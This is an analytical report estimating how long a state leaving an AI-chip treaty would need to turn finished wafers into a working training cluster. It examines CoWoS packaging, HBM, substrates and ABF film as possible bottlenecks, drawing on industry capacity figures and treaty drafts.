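# How Long It Takes to Turn New Chip Wafers into a Working AI Training Cluster After a Treaty Withdrawal

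## What happens between a finished wafer and a working cluster

Companies train large AI models on accelerators, which are processor packages built for AI. Each package holds its own memory and one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A frontier training run needs thousands of accelerators, only a few companies can make them, and a building full of them is hard to hide. Most proposals for an international agreement to limit AI therefore rely on controlling the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Six would track chip production, and two would also cap how many AI chips the parties produce.

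An agreement that tracks chip production leaves the factories running, so a party that later withdraws can turn them to its own use. The other parties will want to know how long they have. The usual term is breakout time, the time an actor needs to complete a prohibited activity once it starts trying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the term for the entire time needed to build a superintelligent AI, which includes the time needed to turn silicon into a cluster.

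Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to turn finished wafers into a running cluster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda of about 400 questions, lists compute breakout time as an open question. This includes how long China or North Korea would need to produce a chip in the class of Nvidia's H100, and how long a state would need to build a covert data center. Any figure for the time from wafers to cluster has to be inferred from commercial data, which cover peacetime trade between companies.

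This section considers a party that withdraws from a treaty permitting monitored chip production, keeps its factories, and switches those that had been making phone and server processors to accelerators. It could have a great deal of capacity to switch. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that in 2025 the four largest accelerator designers used only about 10% of the advanced logic capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that dominates the field. The interval measured here starts when a repurposed factory finishes its first wafers of accelerator dies, and ends when the accelerators are in a powered building, on a working network, and can run one large training job reliably. It excludes designing the chip, retooling the factory and fabricating those first wafers, so the full breakout takes longer, possibly much longer.

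### One accelerator, from wafer to training job

A finished wafer is a disc of silicon 300 mm across with dozens of identical dies on it, some of which don't work. Epoch AI puts the typical share of good dies at advanced nodes at 50 to 85%, and lower for bigger dies. The first step is therefore wafer test, in which a machine lowers fine probes onto the contacts of each die, runs test patterns and records which dies respond correctly. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies, a step called dicing. The manufacturer needs known-good dies, meaning dies tested well enough to trust beside expensive parts, because the next step is hard to undo.

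That step is advanced packaging, and the dominant version is TSMC's CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). The logic dies are placed side by side with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is ordinary DRAM stacked vertically. They sit on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that connects logic to memory. The interposer sits on a substrate, a multilayer organic board that spreads the fine wiring out to the coarser contacts of a circuit board. Packaging can't begin until the memory is on hand, and if it fails, the manufacturer loses both the logic die and the memory.

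Next, in final test, testers run the finished package at operating speed. Often they first put it through burn-in, running it hot and at raised voltage so that weak parts fail in the factory rather than in the cluster. They also bin the packages, which means sorting them by how many of their internal units work and at what speed and power. Binning lets manufacturers use many imperfect chips, since an accelerator with a few dead units can still do useful work.

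The finished accelerator can't train anything yet. Workers mount it on a circuit board with its power-delivery parts, put the boards into servers alongside ordinary processors, and put the servers into racks. A large training job spreads one model over thousands of accelerators that must constantly exchange results, so the racks need switches, network cards and a very large number of cables to work as one machine. They also need a building with enough electricity and cooling, and work on the building should start long before the first rack arrives.

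Last, the operators start a training job. When it crashes, they find the cause, such as a bad cable or an accelerator that computes incorrectly, and start again. One failed part can stall the whole job, so a cluster may not be useful for some time after every rack is installed.

### How long the steps take, and for whom

There are decent estimates for the first half of this chain. In one analysis, Epoch AI places logic fabrication roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaging roughly 8 weeks before. It needed these timings to calculate each chip designer's share of the world's wafer, memory and packaging use from quarterly accelerator sales.

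Because the clock here starts with finished wafers, it matters whether those 16 weeks run from the start of a wafer or from its completion. The analysis doesn't define this. The methodology for Epoch AI's fuller component dataset counts a logic wafer when it is completed and gives a lag to shipment of 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14. The FAQ for the same dataset gives 12 weeks. The 16 weeks probably run from completion too, because both calculations derive wafer supply from TSMC's revenue, which follows shipments of finished wafers, and because a count from wafer start would leave only eight weeks to fabricate, test and dice a leading-edge wafer before packaging began. So the spread between 10 and 16 weeks looks like uncertainty about a rough assumption. Ten weeks is the better figure to use here because its starting point is stated.

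Epoch AI also breaks this time down by step. Wafer test and dicing take about 1 to 4 weeks, and packaging, final assembly and testing take about 8 more, for a total of 9 to 12 weeks from finished wafer to finished accelerator. The dataset doesn't cover racks, networking, cooling or power. Its figures are for TSMC and its partners making established products for customers who had reserved capacity well ahead, not for a new production line.

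Three terms help keep track of that last condition. Process time is how long a unit spends being worked on when nothing is queued ahead of it. Queue time is how long an order waits behind other customers' orders. Lead time, the figure suppliers quote, is the total time from order to delivery, or the sum of the other two. Epoch's lags are close to process times, though they surely include some routine waiting between machines.

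Lead times can be far longer. Epoch AI notes that TSMC's chief executive repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out through 2025 and into 2026. A new customer who ordered in January 2025 and got the first free slot of 2026 would have waited over a year for about two months of work. Lead times also grow with the size of the order. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) put the wait at minutes for someone renting a single accelerator in the cloud, and at three to five years for someone wanting around ten million, because TSMC would have to build new factories first.

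A withdrawing state that controls a packaging plant can remove most of the queue by ordering the plant to drop every other customer, but it can't shorten physical steps such as curing adhesive. A quoted lead time of a year is therefore weak evidence about how long such a state would wait. An eight-week process time is equally weak evidence about a state whose only supplier is abroad and no longer deals with it.

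The ramp, the period in which output climbs from first units to planned volume, adds more time. A cluster needs tens of thousands of accelerators, and the ten-week figure covers only the first. Suppose a line will eventually ship 5,000 a week and the cluster needs 100,000. At full rate from the first day, that takes 20 weeks. If output climbs in a straight line from zero to 5,000 a week over the first eight weeks, the line makes 20,000 in that time instead of 40,000, and the total is 24 weeks. A straight-line ramp adds half its own length to the schedule, as long as the order is too big to finish during the ramp. Real ramps are seldom straight, and a new line that runs into trouble can stay at low output for a while.

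### Two rules for finding the slowest step

People use the word "bottleneck" for two different things, and each has its own arithmetic.

One concerns the rate of output. An accelerator needs all its parts, so finished output per month is the minimum over all the required parts of what each part's supply would allow. Take a state with 1,000 wafers a month, 60 dies on each, and 70% of the dies good. (These numbers, like the others in the table, are invented for the illustration.)

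| Part | Supply per month | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good logic dies | 42,000 | 1 | 42,000 |
| HBM stacks | 160,000 | 8 | 20,000 |
| Packaging capacity | 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 |
| Substrates | 35,000 | 1 | 35,000 |

The state gets 20,000 accelerators a month, less whatever it loses in packaging. The other 22,000 good dies go into storage. Doubling wafer output would only make that stockpile grow faster. Doubling the memory supply would raise output only to 30,000, the most that packaging can handle.

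The other rule is for working out the finishing date, which depends on which steps can overlap. One crew can pour concrete while a factory packages chips and another firm builds switches, but debugging the cluster can't start until it has been assembled. The finishing date is therefore the end of the latest parallel branch, plus the time for the steps that can only come after it. Project planners call the chain of dependent steps that sets this date the critical path.

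To put numbers on it, take the line above at roughly 5,000 accelerators a week. The first accelerators arrive in week 10, and with the ramp the hundred-thousandth arrives in week 34. Say the network equipment is complete in week 30 and the building has power in week 40. Installing the racks and getting a stable job then takes another 6 weeks, so the cluster works in week 46. If engineers cut packaging from eight weeks to four, all the accelerators are ready by week 30 and the cluster still works in week 46. If the builders save 12 weeks, the building is ready in week 28, the accelerators become the last thing to arrive, and the cluster works in week 40. Twelve weeks saved on the building bring the end forward by six. (Operators would in practice install racks as they came, which shortens the tail, but only if there is a powered building to put them in.)

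Both rules apply to the accelerator branch, because its length depends on the monthly rate. If memory limits that rate, more memory means more accelerators a month and an earlier end to the branch. But the cluster won't be finished any sooner if the building sets the finishing date. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives a similar caution about speeding up chip factories: where there are several constraints, a 5% gain in throughput at one point won't necessarily deliver any particular chip sooner.

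### What inspectors would watch, and how much warning they would get

The draft by Scher and colleagues lists the steps a treaty body would monitor. Article VI starts at fabrication and covers HBM, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly, with inspectors tracking each new AI chip until it is in a declared facility. Where such tracking isn't feasible, production must halt. In their notes, the drafters say server assembly is also worth monitoring from the beginning, as are key inputs such as the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on a wafer. The article doesn't separately list network equipment or electricity supply, but it leaves the definition of "relevant hardware" to an annex that hasn't been written yet.

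Article VI would also let the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit the number of AI chips made each year. The stated purpose is to prevent a build-up of capacity that would allow a quick breakout. But the limit covers only AI chips, so a line making phone processors could keep running at full capacity, and those are the wafers a withdrawing state would redirect.

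Under Article XV, a party that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or render them permanently inoperable, under supervision. A state that complied would have no factories to repurpose, so the scenario has to assume that this clause fails. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it could, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear program despite sanctions. Their fallback is Article XII, under which the other parties may act against a state building toward superintelligence, up to military strikes on its AI hardware as a last resort. The time it takes to turn wafers into a cluster is part of the time those parties have to decide whether to act.

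Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a much shorter notice period of four months, which is at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements he compares it with. He reasons from the case of a state outside the agreement that already has enough chips and is starting to build the facilities for them. By Epoch AI's count, the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. His four months therefore cover only construction, at record speed, by a builder that already has the chips.

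A withdrawing state in this scenario is in the opposite position, with factories but no accelerators. A notice period would give it a head start on every branch that doesn't need the new wafers, above all the building, and it could stockpile parts in the meantime. On Finke's figures, twelve months would cover even the gigawatt plan. Four months would not, but the building crews also get the time the factory spends retooling and fabricating its first wafers, which passes before the clock starts.

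## The case that advanced packaging sets the pace

The claim that packaging limits AI hardware dates from the first rush for accelerators. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told the newspaper Nikkei that the industry was short of CoWoS packaging capacity, not AI chips. TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and Liu expected the shortage to ease in a year and a half (Shilov, 2023). SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion*, a supply-chain analysis from the same period, also names CoWoS as the main limit.

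The shortage continued after the year and a half ended in early 2025. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory were the main limits on accelerator production in 2025. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was still calling capacity very short in July 2026. (OSATs are outside companies that assemble and test chips for others.) NDTV later carried a syndicated report based on interviews with more than a dozen executives and analysts. In it, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, says her company needs more packaging capacity, and an unnamed executive says Nvidia is putting billions of dollars into new CoWoS lines at a Taiwanese supplier. If that's right, the investment is better evidence than anyone's description of the market, because Nvidia probably wouldn't pay for lines it didn't need.

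A withdrawing state that repurposes phone-processor factories gets their wafers but not a matching amount of CoWoS capacity, because phone processors mostly go into simpler packages. Unless the state has packaging lines from somewhere else, its good dies pile up in storage.

### How CoWoS joins the parts

The first stage makes the interposer and doesn't involve the accelerator dies. In the main version, which SemiAnalysis describes step by step, technicians print a pattern of holes on a blank silicon wafer and etch them deep into it, but not all the way through. They line the holes with insulator and fill them with copper. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, will carry power and signals between the dies above and the substrate below. Technicians then add several layers of horizontal copper wiring, followed by tiny copper pillars capped with solder, to which the dies will attach.

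An interposer has no transistors, but making one takes the lithography, etching, deposition and polishing machines of a chip factory. According to SemiAnalysis, this is why the leading foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, usually do this kind of packaging themselves, while outside packaging firms have to buy interposers from a foundry. A withdrawing state with chip factories therefore starts with an advantage. It can also save time by making interposers on an older production line while the logic wafers are still in fabrication. Each interposer fits only one processor design, so this work can't start until that design is final.

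The next stage can't start until the dies are ready. A machine called a flip-chip bonder places each known-good logic die and memory stack face down on the interposer wafer. An oven melts the solder, which joins the parts as it cools. A resin called underfill then fills the gaps under the dies to protect the joints from mechanical stress, and a second bake hardens it. A molding machine encases the dies in more resin, and a polisher levels the top. Operators then flip the wafer over and grind the back of the interposer until it is about 100 micrometers thick, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper, and the bottom ends of the copper vias show.

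In the last stage, operators add larger solder bumps to the ground-down side, saw the wafer into pieces that each hold one accelerator's logic and memory, and bond each piece to a substrate.

### Silicon, organic and bridge interposers

TSMC sells CoWoS in three versions. CoWoS-S uses the silicon interposer just described. Its wiring pitch, the distance from one wire to the next, is below one micrometer, according to SemiWiki. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with organic layers, which cost less but have a pitch of about 4 micrometers, so fewer wires fit between logic and memory. CoWoS-L embeds small silicon bridges in an organic interposer, so its wiring is fine where neighboring dies meet and coarse elsewhere.

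TSMC developed CoWoS-L because silicon interposers run into a size limit. A lithography machine prints at most 26 by 33 mm in one exposure, an area called a reticle, and a bigger interposer needs several exposures stitched together accurately. Accelerators have long needed interposers bigger than one reticle. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* reports that the company is mass-producing 5.5-reticle packages and plans a 14-reticle package for 2028. The research arm of DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expects CoWoS-L alone to account for 54.6% of high-end cloud accelerators shipped in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. A withdrawing state wouldn't have to match these packages. If it were in a hurry, it might well accept weaker accelerators and choose a package like that of Nvidia's A100, which used a silicon interposer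 with wiring on only one side.

Heat is the main physical difficulty in all three versions. The parts go through an oven to melt the solder, again to harden the underfill, and again to attach the finished piece to its substrate. Silicon expands much less than organic material as it warms, so the package bends as it cools. Some bumps may then fail to touch their contacts, and joints near the edge can crack. In CoWoS-S the dies sit on a silicon interposer, so most of the strain falls on the bumps between the interposer and the substrate. TSMC describes the organic layers of CoWoS-R as a buffer that absorbs part of this mismatch. The CoWoS-L interposer has silicon and organic material side by side, so parts of the same layer expand by different amounts. Larger packages are harder to make in every version because the mismatch grows with distance from the center.

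Jun He, TSMC's vice president for packaging, said in August 2026 that yields on 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages were consistently above 98%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). But TSMC has been making CoWoS in volume for over a decade. A new operator should expect lower yields at first, though it is hard to estimate how much lower from TSMC's figures.

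### What Epoch AI found for 2025

Epoch AI's supply study is the best quantitative support for the packaging view. It compares the world's supply of three inputs with the amounts that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used for the accelerators they produced in 2025.

For logic, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from its 3 to 5 nm processes by estimated wafer prices, then scaled the result up to cover the whole market, since TSMC has about 90% of it. That gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For memory, it started from market sizes published by Micron, an HBM maker, and arrived at about $31.6 billion. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI interpolated between outside estimates for the end of each year, which gave 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers. All three totals allow for the lag between each step and shipment.

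On the demand side, Epoch AI estimated accelerator sales from company revenues, added inventory for Nvidia and AMD, and used die sizes, yields and memory per chip to calculate how much of each input those accelerators used. It repeated the calculation thousands of times, sampling different values for the uncertain figures. It estimated that the four designers used over 90% of the CoWoS and HBM supply but only about 12% of the advanced logic dies.

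These shares fit the withdrawal scenario unusually well. If all the advanced logic capacity of 2025 had gone to accelerators, it would have supplied enough dies for about eight times as many (100 divided by 12), but the unused packaging capacity would have covered at most about 11% more (100 divided by 90).

The estimate has weaknesses, but I doubt they change the conclusion much. If true CoWoS capacity was 15% higher than the outside estimates, a share of 90% falls to 78%, still far above 12%. A more serious objection is that a high share doesn't prove a shortage. CoWoS has few other uses, so accelerator designers would take most of it even if there were plenty. The share does show that little CoWoS capacity was doing other work that a government could redirect, which is what matters in the first months after withdrawal. The study also can't separate packaging from memory as the constraint,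 since both shares are above 90%.

### Capacity since 2023

Packaging capacity has grown faster than almost anything else in the chip industry. According to estimates used by Epoch AI, TSMC's CoWoS capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

Figures for 2026 and later differ, and none comes from TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* repeats industry estimates from TrendForce, a market research firm. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) repeats figures from a Taiwanese newspaper, and the Italian site TecnoAndroid repeats leaks published in the Taiwanese press. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes her figure to market chatter.

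| Source | Wafers a month | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 in 2026 | The level TSMC could reach during the year |
| Chen, July 2026 | At least 200,000 in 2027 | TSMC's monthly output, point in the year not given |
| TecnoAndroid, September 2026 | 130,000, then 260,000 | TSMC at the end of 2026 and the end of 2028 |
| Tom's Hardware, October 2026 | Over 106,000 in 2026, target of 227,000 in 2027 | TSMC, average or year-end not given |

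The two figures for 2026 are probably compatible, because a steady climb in capacity from about 70,000 to 130,000 over the year would average 100,000, close to the 106,000 in Tom's Hardware. The 227,000 for 2027 looks like a year-end target rather than an average. To average 227,000 after starting at 130,000, TSMC would have to end the year at about 324,000, well above the 260,000 that TecnoAndroid gives for a year later. A steady climb toward 260,000 would reach 195,000 at the end of 2027, so the figures still disagree by about 16%.

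A CoWoS wafer also holds fewer packages as the packages grow. A 300 mm wafer can fit fewer than 15 interposers of 5.5 reticles each, or fewer than six interposers of 14 reticles each, based on area alone. Doubling the number of wafers therefore may not double the number of accelerators if packages are also getting larger.

DIGITIMES forecasts that in 2027 TSMC will package about 22 million high-end accelerators and its customers will need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers, which implies roughly ten accelerators per wafer. (The true number is a little higher because some of those wafers carry other products.) A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would therefore need around 10,000 wafers. TSMC's lines at the end of 2026 could start that many in two or three days, while a small line of 2,000 wafers a month would need five months at full capacity.

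Packaging would thus barely delay a state that held a large part of today's capacity, so it could set the pace only for a state that holds little. Most states are in that position. TSMC's own packaging plants are all in Taiwan, according to TecnoAndroid, and the company flies its Arizona wafers there. China has some lines of its own. A June 2025 DIGITIMES forecast lists the Chinese company SJ Semiconductor among the firms expanding this kind of packaging.

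### Whether the shortage eased in early 2026

TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argues that the main bottleneck moved from packaging to HBM in the first half of 2026, and specifically to which memory makers Nvidia certifies and how much it buys from each. Its evidence on packaging is that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand was expected to shrink from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by the end.

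That number was a forecast by institutional investors, which TrendForce reported in June. By September, Counterpoint Research expected the gap to stay around 20% through 2026 and fall to 10% only in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC Taps GlobalFoundries In $2B AI Chip Deal*. The same month, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that CoWoS and the most advanced wafers were still in short supply. In October, Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC was considering a 20% price increase for CoWoS. TSMC hadn't confirmed it, but an increase that large would suggest the shortage was continuing.

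Earlier forecasts of relief have a poor record too. In June 2025, DIGITIMES thought a shortage in 2026 was unlikely and expected TSMC to end that year with capacity for 88,000 wafers a month. Later estimates of that capacity are about 50% higher, but there is still a shortage.

TechSoda's view has some support, though. Jun He, who runs TSMC's packaging business, said in August that the company hadn't fully met demand but was "getting very close", and he named memory and substrates as the coming bottlenecks. He has a reason to say the bottleneck is elsewhere, but his claim fits the rapid growth in packaging capacity. Packaging and memory were probably both short throughout 2026, and the commercial evidence doesn't show which was scarcer.

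The size of the gap between packaging supply and demand is a poor guide to a withdrawing state's position, because it depends on how many orders customers want to place. TSMC met about 80% of demand in 2023 and, on Counterpoint's estimate, about 80% in 2026, even though its capacity grew eight- to tenfold. For a state that needs one large cluster, the relevant figure is how many wafers its own lines can process.

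### How long a new line takes

A state without enough packaging lines has to build more, and it needs clean-room space first. In 2023 TSMC announced a packaging plant costing nearly $2.9 billion, and rumors at the time put its opening in 2027. A government probably couldn't build such a plant much faster than TSMC does now. In DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026), suppliers said that crews at almost all of TSMC's new plants were working around the clock. A state with chip factories could more quickly clear part of an existing clean room.

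The state may already have the machines to make interposers, but it still needs bonders, ovens, underfill and molding equipment, grinders and saws. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 that equipment once delivered in three to six months was taking as long as eight. In July, Chen had put the wait at at least seven to nine months. Much of this must be queue time, because a bonder presumably takes no longer to build than it did before the rush. By July, TSMC's expected equipment needs had reached 1.9 times its original estimate, and the company was accepting list prices to get its tools on time. A buyer at the front of the queue might wait about three months, but one whose suppliers refused to sell would have to wait until a domestic manufacturer learned to make the tools.

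The last step is qualification, in which engineers run trial packages through the line, adjust temperatures and materials until the yield settles, and stress the packages to see whether the joints hold. Jun He said that buying from several suppliers makes this harder because the materials' mechanical and thermal properties vary. TSMC plans to finalize its validation conditions a year before mass production of a new generation, and it has cut development from about two years per generation to one. Copying an existing process should take less time than that. A state could save more time by skipping some reliability testing and accepting more failures in the cluster.

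Suppose the state orders its packaging tools on the day it has its first wafers, receives them eight months later, and needs another three months (a guess) to install and qualify them. The packaging line then starts in month 11, although the first tested dies have been ready since the first month. If the state places the order a year earlier, at the start of a 12-month notice period, the line is ready before the wafers are. Tool orders are therefore one of the better early signs of a planned breakout, and an inspector who looked only at chip factories would miss them.

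### Ways around CoWoS

Existing lines at outside packaging firms are the quickest source of extra capacity. Shilov reported that analysts in 2023 thought these firms were reluctant to take the work, because one failure in a package with four logic dies and eight memory stacks can cost them thousands of dollars. Orders have since grown so large that the firms now accept them. DIGITIMES expects Taiwan's ASE to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and the American company Amkor to reach 20,000. It forecasts that demand for their CoWoS-like packaging will be 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 figure. That implies about 85,000 wafers in 2026, or 7,000 a month.

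TrendForce's June report gives a much higher figure, with outside firms adding 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Part of the difference may come from what counts as capacity. TSMC has been contracting out some steps of CoWoS, according to 世界新聞網's *台積電號召夥伴 加入衝刺先進封裝*, and a line that does only those steps can't package an accelerator by itself. But even 7,000 wafers a month is enough for about 70,000 accelerators. Much of the planned growth is for server processors, and a government with such a plant on its territory could switch those lines to accelerators within months, once engineers had qualified the new package.

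Intel's EMIB is the most developed alternative to CoWoS. It replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges inside the substrate, which moves some of the difficulty to the substrate maker. TecnoAndroid reports estimates that the newest version, EMIB-T, will have capacity equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in July 2026 that it was meeting its yield and reliability targets, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use an EMIB version for some of its Trainium 3 accelerators in the first half of 2027, and Google to follow with a new chip in 2028. So EMIB could help within a year, but only for a state that controls Intel's lines and has designed its accelerator for them. Switching a finished CoWoS design to EMIB would mean laying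 out the package again.

Panel packaging would come too late. It replaces round wafers with larger rectangular panels, which waste less area on big packages. According to TrendForce, TSMC's version, CoPoS, should reach pilot production in mid-2027 and full volume in 2028 or 2029. Powertech, a smaller Taiwanese firm, plans a joint venture with Broadcom that could start producing in 2028.

Buying interposers from another chipmaker isn't much faster. In October 2026 GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, signed a five-year, $2 billion contract to make silicon interposers at its New York State factory for TSMC. Volume production should begin to ramp in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement, even though GlobalFoundries already makes chips there. According to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*, the deal covers only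 interposers for CoWoS-S and adds no bonding or assembly capacity. A withdrawing state that already has the right kind of factory may likewise not be able to make interposers at once, and it would have to begin that work long before its first wafers.

A state could also give up on HBM. Nearly every chip that uses HBM needs an interposer or a bridge, as The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York* notes, because ordinary substrates can't carry enough fine wires. A die that uses conventional memory on the circuit board can go into the same sort of package as a server processor, and a state that had been making server processors may well have access to packaging lines for them. But conventional memory has less bandwidth, so the arithmetic units would spend more time waiting for data, and the cluster would need more accelerators, power and networking for the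 same training run. The designers also have to choose early, because the memory interface is part of the logic die. If the first wafers carry dies built for HBM, putting them in simpler packages won't solve a shortage of CoWoS.

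## The case that substrates and build-up film set the pace

A state that manages without CoWoS or HBM still has to mount each package on a substrate. Nearly every maker of high-end substrates insulates the wiring with Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), which comes from the Japanese company Ajinomoto.

Palliser Capital (2026), a British activist fund that holds Ajinomoto shares, estimates in its *Ajinomoto Value Enhancement Plan* that build-up film makes up less than 0.1% of the price of an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator, or under $40. Doubling the film's price would barely affect Nvidia's costs, but Nvidia can't build the package without it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that when an input is a tiny part of the cost in an AI supply chain, the real danger is losing it altogether, not a higher price. On this view, a state with good dies, memory and packaging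 lines could still produce nothing if one company stopped shipping film. In a milder case, an ABF shortage held back GPU production in 2021 and 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts critical chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*.

### How a board maker builds a substrate

The board has a stiff core of resin reinforced with glass cloth. Accelerators need T-glass, which expands very little when heated and so keeps a large board flat. Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* describes how glass makers melt silica-rich material at 1,600 to 1,700°C, spin it into yarn and weave very thin cloth. Other companies press the cloth with resin and copper foil into copper-clad laminate, which they sell to substrate makers.

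The substrate maker drills through the core, plates the holes with copper and adds wiring to both faces, one layer at a time. A press laminates a sheet of ABF onto the surface and an oven hardens it. A laser burns tiny holes through the film to the copper below. Technicians coat the surface with a thin seed layer of copper, print the wiring pattern over it in a light-sensitive resist, and electroplate copper into the gaps. The copper also forms in the laser holes, connecting the layer to the one beneath. After stripping the resist and etching off the leftover seed copper, they inspect the layer and start on the next.

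Ibiden, a leading Japanese maker, calls its current top structure 10-X-10, meaning ten of these layers on each side of the core, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026*. A line can build both sides at once, so the board goes through the sequence ten times. If each pass takes three days, which is a guess, the layers would take a month. The core, the outer coating and the final electrical test might add a few more weeks. As with interposers, this work can start while the logic wafers are still in fabrication, once engineers have fixed the layout of the package's contacts.

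### Why larger packages need so much more film

The amount of film in one board is roughly the board's area times its number of layers. Palliser gives the area and layer count for four processors. It also puts the yield of large boards with many layers at about 80%, so a maker has to start about 125 boards to get 100 good ones.

A simple model assumes that fatal defects land at random. The share of good boards is then e^(−kA), where A is the total film area in a board and k is the number of fatal defects per square meter, so yield falls as boards grow. Applying the 80% yield to Blackwell gives a k of about 2.7, which gives the other yields in the table.

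| Processor | Board size, mm | Layers | Film in one board, m² | Modeled yield | Film per good board, m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel PC processor | 42.5 × 37.5 | 10 | 0.016 | 96% | 0.017 |
| Nvidia Hopper | 55 × 55 | 12 | 0.036 | 91% | 0.040 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 80 × 75 | 14 | 0.084 | 80% | 0.105 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 155 × 75 | 18 | 0.209 | 57% | 0.365 |

A good Blackwell board takes about six times as much film as a PC processor's, and a Rubin Ultra board about 22 times as much. The 57% assumes that makers don't improve, so it is probably too low. Bigger boards also warp more as they cool after soldering, and Tom's Hardware reports that organic ones aren't flat enough to use beyond roughly 120 mm a side. A state in a hurry therefore has another reason to choose a smaller package.

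The commercial market, by contrast, is moving to larger boards with more layers. Ibiden's roadmap goes from boards 90 mm square with ten layers a side in 2026 to 110 mm with twelve layers in 2028, and to at least 130 mm with fourteen layers from 2030. Each board would need 1.8 times as much film in 2028 as in 2026, and 2.9 times as much by 2030, before counting boards lost to defects. Ajinomoto plans to raise its capacity by only about 50% by 2030. Ibiden's figures are for the largest boards, not the average, but they make the forecasts of a long shortage plausible.

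### Who makes the film, the cloth and the boards

Ajinomoto's reported share of the film market is fairly well supported. Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026), a summary of the company's own briefing, puts it above 95%. TrendForce (2025) relays a matching figure from Nikkei, and Palliser estimates nearly 100% for AI data centers. These numbers may all come from Ajinomoto, but no rival seems to dispute them, and the next-largest supplier, Sekisui Chemical, has only a few percent.

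It is less clear that the film itself is scarce. Ajinomoto was making about 2 million square meters a month at full utilization in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But Quartr notes that the company could increase output by moving from one shift to several, so "full" may mean one full shift. Ajinomoto opened a plant in Gunma in 2025 and is expanding it in phases. It plans to start building the next one, in Gifu, in 2028 and to begin production there in 2032, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026). Ajinomoto's chief executive says in Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material* that the company can cover demand until 2030 and could open the Gifu plant earlier if customers need it.

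Goldman Sachs, however, expects ABF substrate supply to fall short of demand by about 10% in the second half of 2026, 21% in 2027 and 42% in 2028. Both could be right, because Goldman's forecast is for finished substrates. Substrate makers can have plenty of film and still run short of plating lines or glass cloth.

Glass cloth looks like the tighter material. Tom's Hardware reports that Nittobo, another Japanese company, makes about 90% of the world's T-glass. ZDNet Korea's *프리스마크 "日닛토보 T-글래스 공급부족 갈수록 커진다"* cites figures from the research firm Prismark showing that Nittobo can make 500,000 square meters (presumably a month), while four Taiwanese and Chinese rivals can make 300,000 to 350,000 between them. That gives Nittobo about 60% of capacity. Much of the difference is probably because the big chip companies have insisted on Nittobo's cloth, leaving its rivals with the less demanding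 orders.

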